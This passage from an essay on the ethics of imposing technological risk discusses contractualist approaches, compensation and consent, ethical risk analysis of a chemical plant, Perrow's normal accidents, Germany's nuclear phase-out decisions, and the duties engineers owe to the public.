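Johann Frick's case, by contrast, supports judging a policy by each person's prospects rather than by outcomes. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The second has a 999 in 1,000 chance of leaving each child unharmed but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Most people would choose the second for their own child. Judged by outcomes, however, a government would have to choose the first, because death is worse for a child than a paralysed leg. Scanlon first judged by outcomes and later came to favour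 prospects. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have had to live with, which requires some way of comparing the two.

Aaron James described the choice as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects may amount to cost-benefit analysis. But an example from Hansson shows that judging by prospects and cost-benefit analysis can give opposite answers. Only one repairman can stop a gas leak inside a chemical factory, and he has a 0.9 chance of dying if he goes in. If the managers release the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten deaths are expected.

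Minimising expected deaths requires sending the repairman. If objections are judged by prospects, his is 900 times as strong as any neighbour's, so the managers have to release the gas. Judging by outcomes probably favours sending him, because somebody is likely to die either way and some contractualists would choose to harm fewer people when the harms are equally serious. Judging by prospects therefore protects individuals from concentrated risk, but here it leads to about nine more expected deaths. If the repairman volunteered, much of the conflict would disappear.

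Judging by outcomes may also be less restrictive than it appears. Endörfer applies it at full strength only when a victim is foreseeable, which he takes to mean that each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. He says this makes at least one victim nearly certain, although the probability is only about 63% if the risks are independent. A single chlorine plant might have a 1 in 250 chance of a large release in forty years, which is well below either level. But a country with 4,000 such plants would expect about 16 large releases in that time, and the wind would blow four of them over a town. Whether victims are foreseeable therefore depends on whether we judge one plant or the policy that permits them all.

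### Paying for the risk or for the harm

Contractualists on both sides can agree that a company should compensate the people it endangers, but they may disagree about when. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being seriously injured by falling aircraft parts, and Jeb loses an arm.

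Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. With about ten victims, each scheme costs $5 million. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would value the two schemes equally beforehand, and would prefer $1 in advance to the promise of $500,000 if injured. Endörfer argues that anyone who judges only by prospects therefore has no objection to giving Jeb a dollar in advance and nothing more when he loses his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

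Most people would rather have the insurance, because losing an arm without help would ruin them. Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger advance payment would overcome this preference, and Jeb would still get nothing after the accident. Defenders of judging by prospects can also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, judging by prospects is still callous. If the duty is as generous as full compensation, judging by outcomes would permit the flights too, so judging by prospects would no longer have the advantage of being less restrictive.

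That second reply is weaker than the first. People who judge by prospects could accept a generous duty to help without giving up their theory, and they would still be less restrictive than people who judge by outcomes about deaths, which no payment can compensate for. Endörfer accepts that judging by outcomes would prohibit the flights if falling parts would foreseeably kill somebody and stopping the flights would place no comparable burden on anyone. He suggests that airlines should perhaps not fly over houses in that case. For injuries like Jeb's, his argument strongly supports paying victims after the accident, whether or not everyone has already been compensated for the risk.

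Compensation cannot justify every risk. Endörfer imagines someone who points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at other people's legs, pulls the trigger once and pays in full for any injury. The victims could still object to being treated that way.

### Why consent cannot settle every case

Requiring the consent of everyone exposed to a risk, as the repairman's case suggests, would give each person a veto. Any resident could stop all driving in the town, and a driver could stop that resident from burning coal for heat. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". The chlorine company could probably obtain the woman's consent, but it would also need consent from everyone else within range, any of whom could hold out for an enormous payment.

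Philosophers have therefore asked what people would agree to under fair conditions. Harsanyi argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the best average outcome. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The chlorine plant might pass Harsanyi's test and fail Rawls's, so imagined consent gives no clear answer until someone chooses a rule for dealing with risk. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) adds that real people differ in how much risk they will take, and that some could reasonably reject any common threshold. The paper proposes adjusting contractualism to a population's average risk preferences, though an unusually cautious resident would still have to live with more risk than she wants.

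Voting, public hearings and compensation can each partly substitute for consent. Voting gives each adult an equal say and lets a community settle a matter on which its members will never all agree. But the people near a plant are usually a small minority of a country's voters, as they were at Canvey Island. A public hearing can reveal facts that the company has missed, such as a nursery within range of the gas, and make officials answer objections, but it does not give residents the power to refuse. Compensation can turn a net loss into a net gain, but accepting it resembles consent only if residents know the risk and could have said no. Staying in the area is weak evidence of consent, because some people cannot afford to move.

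None of these procedures includes people who do not yet exist. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) discusses a case that Rahul Kumar takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living for a century but may release deadly radiation several hundred years later. Kumar argues that the community wrongs those later generations even if the radiation never escapes, just as people can wrong their neighbours by gambling with their safety. Nobody can ask future people for their consent, so someone has to judge the risk on their behalf.

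### Accepted and acceptable

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, the philosopher Behnam Taebi (2017) separates two questions that public debates often confuse. Social acceptance means that people put up with a technology, while ethical acceptability is a judgement about whether they should have to, given who bears the risks, who gains and what alternatives exist. A survey can show that people accept a technology, but not that it is ethically acceptable.

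Whether people accept a risk is a separate question from whether it is acceptable. A town may welcome a plant because it needs the jobs and has never seen an estimate of the risk, and the plant may still be unacceptable. Another town may oppose a well-designed waste depot that may well be acceptable, since the risk is tiny and the town produces much of the waste. Hansson draws the same distinction when he reports that proposed limits for fatal risks usually lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These limits reflect what people accept, and he warns that they are not objective.

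Taebi argues that governments need both ethical analysis and surveys of public opinion. Residents often know things about a risk that outsiders overlook, so an ethical analysis that leaves out their views lacks relevant evidence. But opinion surveys can miss people in other countries and future generations.

### A chemical plant beside a poor neighbourhood

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turned these concerns into a practical method intended to supplement ordinary risk analysis. Analysts first identify who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have more than one role, so the analysts then look for troubling combinations of roles before examining fairness, rights and power in more detail.

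*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to blockchain networks, singles out two such combinations. In the first, people decide and benefit without sharing the risk, which gives them a reason to take too much. In the second, people are exposed to the risk but don't benefit from it and cannot influence the decisions.

Suppose a company can build a chemical plant beside either a rich neighbourhood or a poor one. Each has 2,000 residents, and the plant would expose each resident of the chosen neighbourhood to a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed by it each year. The plant would produce £5 million a year in benefits, mostly for owners and customers who live elsewhere. Land in the poor neighbourhood costs £300,000 a year less.

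2,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.04 expected deaths a year

0.04 × £2 million = £80,000 a year

The plant easily passes a cost-benefit test at either site, even if the analyst gives the deaths ten times the weight. Since the expected deaths are the same at both sites, the test favours the one with cheaper land. It is likely to favour the same neighbourhood for the next hazardous plant, and each new plant may lower land prices there further.

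The method gives a different picture. The owners decide and benefit but live out of range. Plant workers are exposed and benefit through their wages, but have little say. Most residents are only exposed. Hermansson and Hansson's earlier version of the method has seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply to a new generation of small nuclear reactors. Plausible answers for the chemical plant would be:

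| Question | Answer for the poor neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| How much do the exposed people benefit? | Very little, since few work at the plant or buy its products |
| Are the risks and benefits fairly distributed? | No, especially if other hazardous sites are already nearby |
| Could compensation or redistribution make this less unfair? | Yes, because the company saves £300,000 a year on land |
| How much do the exposed people decide? | They can speak at a hearing but cannot refuse |
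| Do they have all the relevant information? | Only if the company explains the risk in terms they can check |
| Are there exposed people who cannot take part? | Yes, including young children and future residents |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, the owners do |

The plan as it stands fails Hansson's criterion, although the plant easily passes the cost-benefit test. Building beside the rich neighbourhood would cost £300,000 more a year and save no lives, and a defender of cost-benefit analysis can fairly call that the price of a more equal distribution.

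The company could instead share the saving with the residents, who make it possible by bearing the risk. An equal split of the £300,000 would give each resident £150 a year, while the risk to each is valued at £40 a year, using the same value per death. If the company also promised full compensation after an accident, paid for residents to hire their own safety expert and let them reject the plant, it would have a good case for building there. If it only held a public hearing, residents would still bear the risk for other people's benefit.

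## The view that some hazards should not be accepted at any estimated probability

People living beside a chemical plant might reasonably accept it if the terms were good enough, but some philosophers, sociologists and politicians think a few technologies are unacceptable on any terms. They would refuse a nuclear power station, for example, even if engineers estimated that it would have a disastrous accident only once in a million years.

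Some people who hold this view distrust the estimate because they think nobody can foresee every way a hazardous system might fail. Others would reject the hazard even if the estimate were correct, because they think nobody is entitled to risk so much that belongs to other people.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason for distrusting the estimates in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999). His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow written for a university course, describes four failures that came together within thirteen seconds:

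1. Two pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal.
2. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have warned the operators.
3. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have. It then stuck open, and cooling water drained away.
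4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat. Water escaped for more than two hours, until a third of it was gone. The operators thought the system was too full because their instruments were misleading, so they cut back the emergency water supply, as their procedures required. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

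Each of these failures was minor and had a backup. The danger came from their combination, which nobody had foreseen and the operators could not work out in time. Perrow called this a normal accident because it resulted from the way the system was built, not because such accidents are frequent.

In Perrow's theory, a system is prone to normal accidents if it has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators cannot see. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, for example, scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi and tore open an oil tank where it adjoined the pump room. The oil took a path that no designer had planned, seeping into the pump room and then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

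The other property is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. The steps in a tightly coupled process happen fast and in a fixed order, and operators have few backups other than those the designers provided. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, someone can postpone the lecture.

| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
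| Mostly simple, expected interactions | Dams, railways | Assembly lines, post offices |
| Many complex interactions | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft | Universities, mines |

Engineers usually respond to a possible failure by adding a backup. Perrow objected that each backup makes the system more complex and may create a new kind of accident. At Chernobyl, operators were testing a safety system when they lost control of the reactor.

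Backups can also fail together. In the earlier calculation for the chlorine plant, the automatic valve and the operator's response both failed in 1 leak in 1,000. Suppose that in 1 leak in 100, whatever broke the pipe also cut the power to both:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.011

Both barriers would then fail together about eleven times as often, and the plant would have a large release once in about 900 years instead of once in 10,000. An analyst who thinks of the power cut can include it in the estimate, but Perrow argued that a complex system will have other connections that nobody has thought of.

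Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Operators need the freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly, because any deviation spreads. He thought no organisation could fully meet both demands.

### What Perrow would abandon

Perrow did not want to close every complex, tightly coupled system. He weighed how many people each technology could kill in one accident against the cost of doing without it. He was especially concerned about bystanders and future generations, who neither run the system nor choose to use it. On this basis he recommended:

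- abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons;
- restricting some shipping and work with recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms;
- keeping and improving chemical plants, aviation, mining, fossil-fuel power stations and road transport.

After the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011) repeated that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist", whatever people do to make them safe.

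These verdicts rest on more than the theory of normal accidents. In Perrow's scheme, chemical plants and aircraft are as complex and tightly coupled as nuclear plants, yet he would keep them. He would abandon nuclear power because he thought its worst accidents would be much larger and other energy sources could replace it. Dams have simpler interactions, but the Banqiao collapse killed far more people than any reactor accident has.

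Perrow also considered only accidents. *Book Review* points out that this omits the main harm from fossil fuels, which is pollution from power stations working normally. His choice to keep coal and abandon nuclear power therefore ignored most of the deaths coal causes.

Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic about organisations. They have studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other dangerous operations with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they credit, including independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a danger, and learning from near misses. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of Perrow's book, Steven Kelman, the critic of cost-benefit analysis, asked how far experience would make the interactions less unexpected. Experience seems to have helped a great deal in aviation, where flying has become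 many times safer since 1984 although airliners have become more complex.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more support for Perrow's. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters with orders to take off. An officer stopped them before they left the ground.

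The evidence supports a weaker claim than Perrow's. Organisations can make normal accidents much rarer, but they cannot show that they have found every dangerous combination of failures. The remaining uncertainty is acceptable for airliners because the industry can survive a crash and learn from it. It is a reason to refuse a technology only if a single accident would be intolerable.

### Jonas on gambling with other people's future

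The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain what would make an accident intolerable. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979, includes an argument about gambling with what belongs to others:

1. Almost anything a person does affects other people, so everyone sometimes gambles with other people's interests. A ban on all such gambles would make action impossible.
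2. Nobody may stake everything that other people have in order to gain something. A leader may risk a nation's whole future to save it from destruction, but not to make it richer.
3. Humanity's existence may never be the stake. People now alive have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who would have come after them.
4. When a technology might have such effects, people should therefore give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of success.

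Jonas gave another reason for the last step of this argument. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, but modern technology takes large steps quickly. Once a society has taken one, its economy may come to depend on the technology, making the next step hard to avoid. Jonas therefore argued for caution before the first step.

The distinction between avoiding a disaster and making a gain is the most useful part of the argument. It explains why a surgeon may attempt an operation that will probably kill a dying patient, but nobody may expose a healthy person to the same danger for money. People can still disagree about how to apply the distinction, because supporters of a dangerous technology can usually describe it as a way to avoid a disaster. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, say it helps prevent severe climate change.

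Strictly applied, Jonas's argument covers very few technologies. A large nuclear war might destroy the future of humanity, but a reactor accident would not. People killed in a reactor accident lose everything, but so do people killed in car accidents, and Jonas did not want to ban every activity that might kill somebody. Using his argument against reactors requires extending it to the future of a region or a country. That extension is reasonable, because a community that loses its land for generations cannot simply start again, but the argument weakens as the stake gets smaller.

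### The Kalkar decision

German judges had to decide how the law should treat this kind of danger. In 1972 the authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. An appeal court thought that parliament should have set more specific rules for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on it in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

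The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear power, but they held that parliament had done so in the Act. They also held that the Act's open wording was an advantage, because it required regulators to demand more precautions as knowledge improved, whereas a fixed safety standard would soon be out of date.

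The judges held that the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability had to be. They did not require the state to rule out every accident. Regulators could license a reactor only if, by the current state of science and technology, serious damage appeared to be practically excluded. The court did not express this test as a number, so a very low estimate was not enough if experts could still see a realistic way for the damage to happen.

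The court also reasoned that demanding absolute certainty would misunderstand the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every technology that needs a licence. The uncertainty remaining beyond the threshold of "practical reason" was inescapable, and all citizens had to bear it as a burden of living in society.

This is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it does not show that citizens have to bear the risk of a breeder reactor. Although uncertainty about reactors is unavoidable, a country can choose not to build them. The burden is also unequal, since a farmer a mile away is in more danger than someone at the other end of the country. The judges dealt with the first difficulty by leaving the choice of technology to parliament. They added that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if new developments called it into question.

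The court later required more than the mere thought of a catastrophe to stop a project. In 2010 it considered a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, quotes the court's standard that current knowledge must "completely" rule out a disaster of "apocalyptic magnitude". But the judges rejected her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the experiments could cause one. Without that requirement, anyone could stop any research by imagining a large enough disaster.

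The Kalkar reactor never operated. Its builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but the state government refused to let them load the fuel, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### The Ethics Commission of 2011

Germany decided in 2002 to phase out its nuclear reactors. In late 2010, under Angela Merkel's government, parliament allowed the remaining seventeen to run for an average of twelve more years. Three months later, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima, and three reactor cores melted.

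Merkel had the seven oldest reactors shut down temporarily, along with one that had technical problems. She also asked two groups for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a technical body, examined the plants. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, a new group of seventeen members, had eight weeks to consider whether Germany should use nuclear power at all.

Schreurs, who was one of the members, writes in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* (2014) that they included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, academics, former politicians and the head of the chemical company BASF, who worried about the cost to industry. Neither the nuclear industry nor environmental campaign groups had a representative.

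*Germany's energy transition* (2011), by the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, described two conflicting positions that both had strong support among the commission's members.

Members who took the position of categorical rejection objected to multiplying the size of a nuclear disaster by its probability. Engineers calculate the probability on assumptions about what a plant will have to withstand, such as the highest possible tsunami, and Fukushima had shown that such an assumption could be wrong. These members thought it unethical to dismiss anything beyond those assumptions as "residual risk". They also argued that nobody could set limits to the area, duration or social effects of the worst accident, so there was nothing definite to weigh against the benefits. They held that such an accident would be something that "no one is authorised to ask of other people", and that the only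 way to rule it out was to stop using reactors.

Other members favored comparative weighing. Because no source of energy is free of risk, they wanted to compare the full consequences of each source, from mining to waste, and take account of how likely those consequences were. Whether nuclear power was the right choice could therefore differ between countries and change over time. They argued that in Germany, renewable energy and greater efficiency could replace the reactors at a lower risk to health and the environment.

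The members never settled this disagreement, but each side conceded something. Those who favoured weighing risks accepted that a rational person need not rank options by expected harm, and may treat one huge accident as worse than many small ones with the same expected harm. Those who rejected nuclear power categorically accepted that society has a duty to consider what will happen if it gives up reactors. These concessions allowed them all to agree to close the reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, which they thought would take ten years at most.

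The members could agree because they believed safer replacements were available. Schreurs says that if there had been no other source of energy, one might have argued that Germany had to live with the risks. Without a good alternative, the commission would have split, because one group would still have had to reject reactors and the other might have chosen to keep them.

The agreement also depended on what replaced the reactors. The commission held that reactors should run only until a "less risky energy supply" could take over, and it warned against simply burning more fossil fuel. It thought the first eight could close at once because Germany had spare capacity. But much of the replacement power came from coal, which caused the additional deaths described earlier. Judged by deaths, coal was not less risky, so the early closures did not meet the condition the members had agreed on.

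### What had changed since 2010?

Germany's parliament passed the new phase-out by 513 votes to 79 in the summer of 2011, months after extending the reactors' lives. Critics asked what it had learned between the two decisions. *Atomausstieg. Ist der Ausstieg eine Enteignung?*, an article on whether the phase-out amounted to expropriation, objected that in December 2010 parliament and nearly all experts had considered the country's reactors safe.

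The facts about German reactors had hardly changed. The reactors do not face tsunamis of the kind that hit Fukushima, and the Reactor Safety Commission found that they had "a high degree of robustness". The Ethics Commission itself said that the risks were the same as before and only people's perception of them had changed.

That statement understates the case for a higher estimate. Fukushima was evidence that careful engineers in a rich country could leave out something important, which is a reason to trust similar engineers elsewhere a little less. Schreurs reports that the members discussed airliners, which had become larger than the ones German reactors were designed to withstand. A reasonable person could therefore have raised the estimate for Germany, but probably not by enough to turn an acceptable risk into an intolerable one within six months.

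The largest change was in how much risk Germans were willing to accept. Politics sped up this change. Two weeks after the accident, Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for decades, and the Green Party took over leadership of the state.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) rejected the energy companies' argument that it was irrational to reverse a decision without new findings about the danger. The judges accepted the nearly unanimous opinion that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. But they held that whether to allow a high-risk technology is a political decision, and that parliament may respond to a change in how much risk the public will tolerate. Even a "political reassessment" of the willingness to accept residual risk was a legitimate reason to end nuclear power sooner.

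The judges also ruled that public fear alone will often not justify a sudden change that destroys investments people made in good faith. Parliament therefore owed the companies a settlement for some of the electricity allowances they had held since 2002 and could no longer use, and for money they had invested because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

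In its 1978 Kalkar decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that citizens must bear the remaining risk of a technology that parliament has chosen. In 2016 it held that parliament may choose differently. The two judgments are compatible because neither required Germany to use or refuse nuclear power.

The timetable shows that the government did not adopt the categorical position. It allowed nine reactors to keep running, the last of them until the end of 2022. Kersten calls this "delayed acceleration" and notes the paradox that Germany judged the risk too great to accept and then accepted it for another decade. He finds the law consistent because its aim was to end the risk, and parliament could also consider energy supply, prices and the climate. But people who believe that nobody may impose this risk on others cannot easily justify ten more years of it. They have to compare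 risks and argue that closing every reactor at once would have done too much harm.

### Refusing one hazard means choosing another

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible serious harm even without proof that it will occur. He argued that such a principle forbids every option, because each has some possible serious harm. For example, banning reactors may lead to more coal burning, but keeping them may lead to a meltdown. In his view, people think the principle guides them only because they notice some dangers, such as the one most recently in the news, and overlook others.

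Refusing a hazard regardless of its probability can increase expected deaths. In a hypothetical case, a country must choose between two sources of electricity. One kills 100 people every year. The other normally kills nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. Refusing the second source for fifty years would avoid a 1 in 200 chance of such an accident, but result in 4,500 more expected deaths overall.

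The result depends heavily on the estimate. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, accepting the hazard and refusing it lead to the same number of expected deaths. Someone who suspects that the engineers' figure is ten times too low therefore has a strong case for refusing, but anyone who trusts the figure and still refuses has to explain why preventing the one accident justifies 4,500 deaths.

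Sunstein's objection defeats any rule against accepting serious risks. It is less effective against a rule that compares options by their worst outcomes. In the example, the first source can never kill 100,000 people in one year, so a country that chooses it avoids the great accident without accepting another danger of the same kind. Sunstein accepted a limited rule like this in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). It can make sense to avoid an option if its worst possible outcome is far worse than those of the others, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding it does not require giving up too much.

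The choice between coal and nuclear power is a harder case, because coal contributes to climate change, whose worst effects could be larger and last longer than those of any reactor accident. Comparing worst outcomes therefore doesn't clearly favour refusing nuclear power if a country would burn more coal instead.

### Learning from mistakes

Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* also argues that refusing new risks preserves old ones, and adds that refusal prevents learning. Wildavsky thought that societies become safer mainly by trial and error, correcting mistakes as they discover them. People who demand proof of safety in advance want trials without errors. In his view, this means having no trials, and so learning nothing about the dangers or the benefits. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, to attempts to predict every danger.

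Much of the history of engineering supports him. Steam boilers once exploded often, and engineers learned from the explosions how to build and inspect boilers safely. If governments had banned boilers until someone could prove them safe, nobody would have gained that knowledge.

But trial and error works only if people survive their errors and notice them soon enough to correct them. Supporters of categorical rejection on the Ethics Commission likewise argued that roads and buildings become safer because people learn from damage, but that people cannot rely on this process for nuclear plants because the worst accident must never happen.

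That overstates the difference. The nuclear industry improved its control rooms and training after Three Mile Island, so it has learned from accidents short of the worst. The reply is stronger for radioactive waste, because a leak caused by a mistake today might not appear for thousands of years. It is strongest for nuclear war, where one error might leave nobody able to use the lesson.

A society can also keep its errors small. The Scientist's *And Grappling With Its Risks* reviews *Averting Catastrophe*, in which Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They expected to find bungled regulation but found "a surprisingly intelligent process". In one of their cases, recombinant DNA, scientists paused some experiments in 1974 for fear of creating dangerous organisms. They resumed work in sealed laboratories with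 weakened bacteria, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. This kept most of the benefits of trial and error, and it resembles Perrow's advice to restrict the technology rather than abandon it. This approach would not work for a hazard that people can test only at full scale.

### Which hazards to refuse

The arguments for refusing a hazard at any estimated probability are most convincing when it has four features. Its worst realistic accident would cause more loss than the rest of society could absorb. The damage would be irreversible, at least for many generations. The people exposed cannot leave or refuse, either because the danger reaches everywhere or because they have not been born. Finally, something else could provide the same benefit without a comparable danger.

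| | Chlorine plant | German reactors in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Part of a town | A region, possibly across borders |
| Irreversibility | Deaths, but the town can recover | Deaths, and some land unusable for decades or longer |
| No exit | Some neighbours cannot afford to move | Many people could leave the area, but future generations inherit the waste |
| Alternatives | Often available, depending on the use | Renewables, but not enough to replace every reactor at once |

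No single feature is enough to rule out a hazard at every estimated probability. Every fatal accident is irreversible for its victims, and many people cannot avoid the danger from traffic. If the only feature present is an available alternative, the ordinary duty to reduce risk already requires a company to consider it. A low estimate is insufficient when the harm is both extensive and irreversible, because nobody can correct the estimate after the accident and try again. When people also cannot avoid the hazard, those who choose to accept it are risking what belongs to others.

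Whether to refuse a hazardous technology usually depends on whether there is an alternative. Without one, refusal may itself cause a disaster, as ending ammonia production worldwide would. A country may then have to accept even a very serious hazard for a time, while it limits the number of sites and looks for a replacement.

Someone who wants to refuse a hazard also has to describe a credible way the disaster could happen, as the CERN case shows. They don't need a reliable probability, but it isn't enough to point out that nobody can prove a disaster impossible, since that is true of almost everything.

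By these tests, Germany had a reasonable case for building no more reactors. A reactor's worst accident could ruin a region, and the country had time to develop other energy sources before it needed new plants. Its case for closing working reactors while it still burned coal was much weaker, because coal was killing people every year and keeping the reactors open could have reduced coal use.

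## What individual engineers owe to the people they put at risk

Parliaments, regulators and companies decide whether to run a hazardous plant, but they rely on engineers to tell them how it could fail. Suppose an engineer at the chlorine plant discovers that one power cable feeds both the automatic valve and the control-room alarm. A leak that also cut that cable would disable both barriers, as in the earlier example of a power cut. If 1 leak in 100 did this, the risk to the woman downwind would be about 1 in 18,000 a year, eleven times what the company's safety report implies. The engineer asks for a second cable, but the plant manager refuses because such a leak seems too unlikely to justify the cost.

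The engineer could accept the decision, go to the regulator or tell the neighbours. Engineers have disagreed for decades about which of these they owe to the public.

### Three views of the engineer's duty

The American civil engineer Samuel Florman, who wrote about the profession from the 1970s onwards, thought engineers should do honest and competent work for their employers within the law and technical standards, while society set the goals and limits through legislation, regulation and the courts. Engineers disagree about nuclear power and weapons just as other people do, and Florman saw no reason to let them decide such questions for everyone else according to their own consciences. He also thought carelessness caused more accidents than wickedness, so the public gained most from engineers who were good at their jobs.

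This view respects democratic choice, but it depends on the law keeping up with the technology and on regulators knowing the facts. In the cable case, the authorities examined a safety report that wrongly assumed the two barriers were independent, and they can't correct that error unless someone tells them about it.

In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that their first obligation was to protect a client's or employer's interests. By the 1970s the main American engineering codes had put the public first. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules them in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Whitbeck argues in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* that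 the best codes record what engineers have learned from problems in practice, including which duty comes first when safety conflicts with a client's confidentiality.

"Paramount" cannot mean that engineers must remove every risk, because then nobody could build a bridge. The codes do not specify how much risk is too much, or whose judgement should prevail when two competent engineers disagree. Enforcement is also weak. A state board can take away an engineer's licence, but most engineers in American industry work without one.

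A third view gives engineers the duty to inform the public, which then decides. Broome (1987), in *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies*, started from the claim, then gaining ground among engineering academics, that engineering is not a science. Unlike scientists, who can wait for better evidence, engineers have to choose a wall thickness by a deadline, and they fill the gaps in their knowledge with rules of thumb. One such rule is the safety factor of two or three for a bridge, which works well but is not derived from any theory.

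Broome concluded that engineers should tell the public where the scientific knowledge behind their judgements ends, and how much unscientific practices influence those judgements. He was particularly concerned with judgements that a hazardous technology is fit for people to consent to. Residents who hear an engineer call a plant safe may take this as a scientific result.

At the chlorine plant, such a disclosure might state that the valve's failure rate comes from test records, while the operator's 1 in 10 is a conventional figure. It might also state that the estimate assumes independent barriers and that one of the company's engineers disputes this. Many residents would find the information hard to use, and a company might treat disclosure as permission. Residents who know about the cable still cannot veto the plant, but they can ask better questions at a hearing or hire an expert to ask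 them.

### Engineering as an experiment on the public

Broome cited *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), a textbook by the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger, who compared engineering to an experiment on society. Engineers begin a project with incomplete knowledge of their materials, the conditions it will operate in and how people will use it, so they cannot be sure of the outcome. They learn much of what they know by watching finished products. Unlike medical researchers, they rarely have a control group, and the people affected often don't know that they are taking part.

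Martin and Schinzinger gave engineers some of the duties of a medical researcher. They said engineers should protect the people exposed, respect their right to consent, try to foresee side effects and keep monitoring a product after delivery. Where engineers cannot ask each person, Martin and Schinzinger would accept consent from a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure, provided the relevant information has circulated widely in an understandable form.

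In 2016 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned the comparison into sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment with a new technology. He grouped them under principles from medical ethics:

| Principle | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The experimenters contain the risks, monitor them, expand gradually, avoid lock-in and are able and willing to stop. |
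| Doing good | Social benefits are likely, and it is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | A democratically legitimate body has approved the experiment. The people exposed know about it, can influence it and can withdraw. |
| Justice | Risks and benefits are fairly shared, vulnerable people have extra protection, and any harm is reversible or the victims receive compensation. |

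A large dam does badly on several of these. Its builders can fill the reservoir slowly and watch for leaks, but they can hardly remove the dam later, and families downstream can withdraw only by moving. The comparison fits a standard bridge poorly, because engineers already know nearly everything that matters about such bridges.

The conditions help an engineer who has doubts about a project make a specific objection that a manager can check, such as "We have no way to stop this once it starts." Saying only that "the risk is too high" is likely to start an argument about a number that nobody knows well.

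### Responsibility before and after an accident

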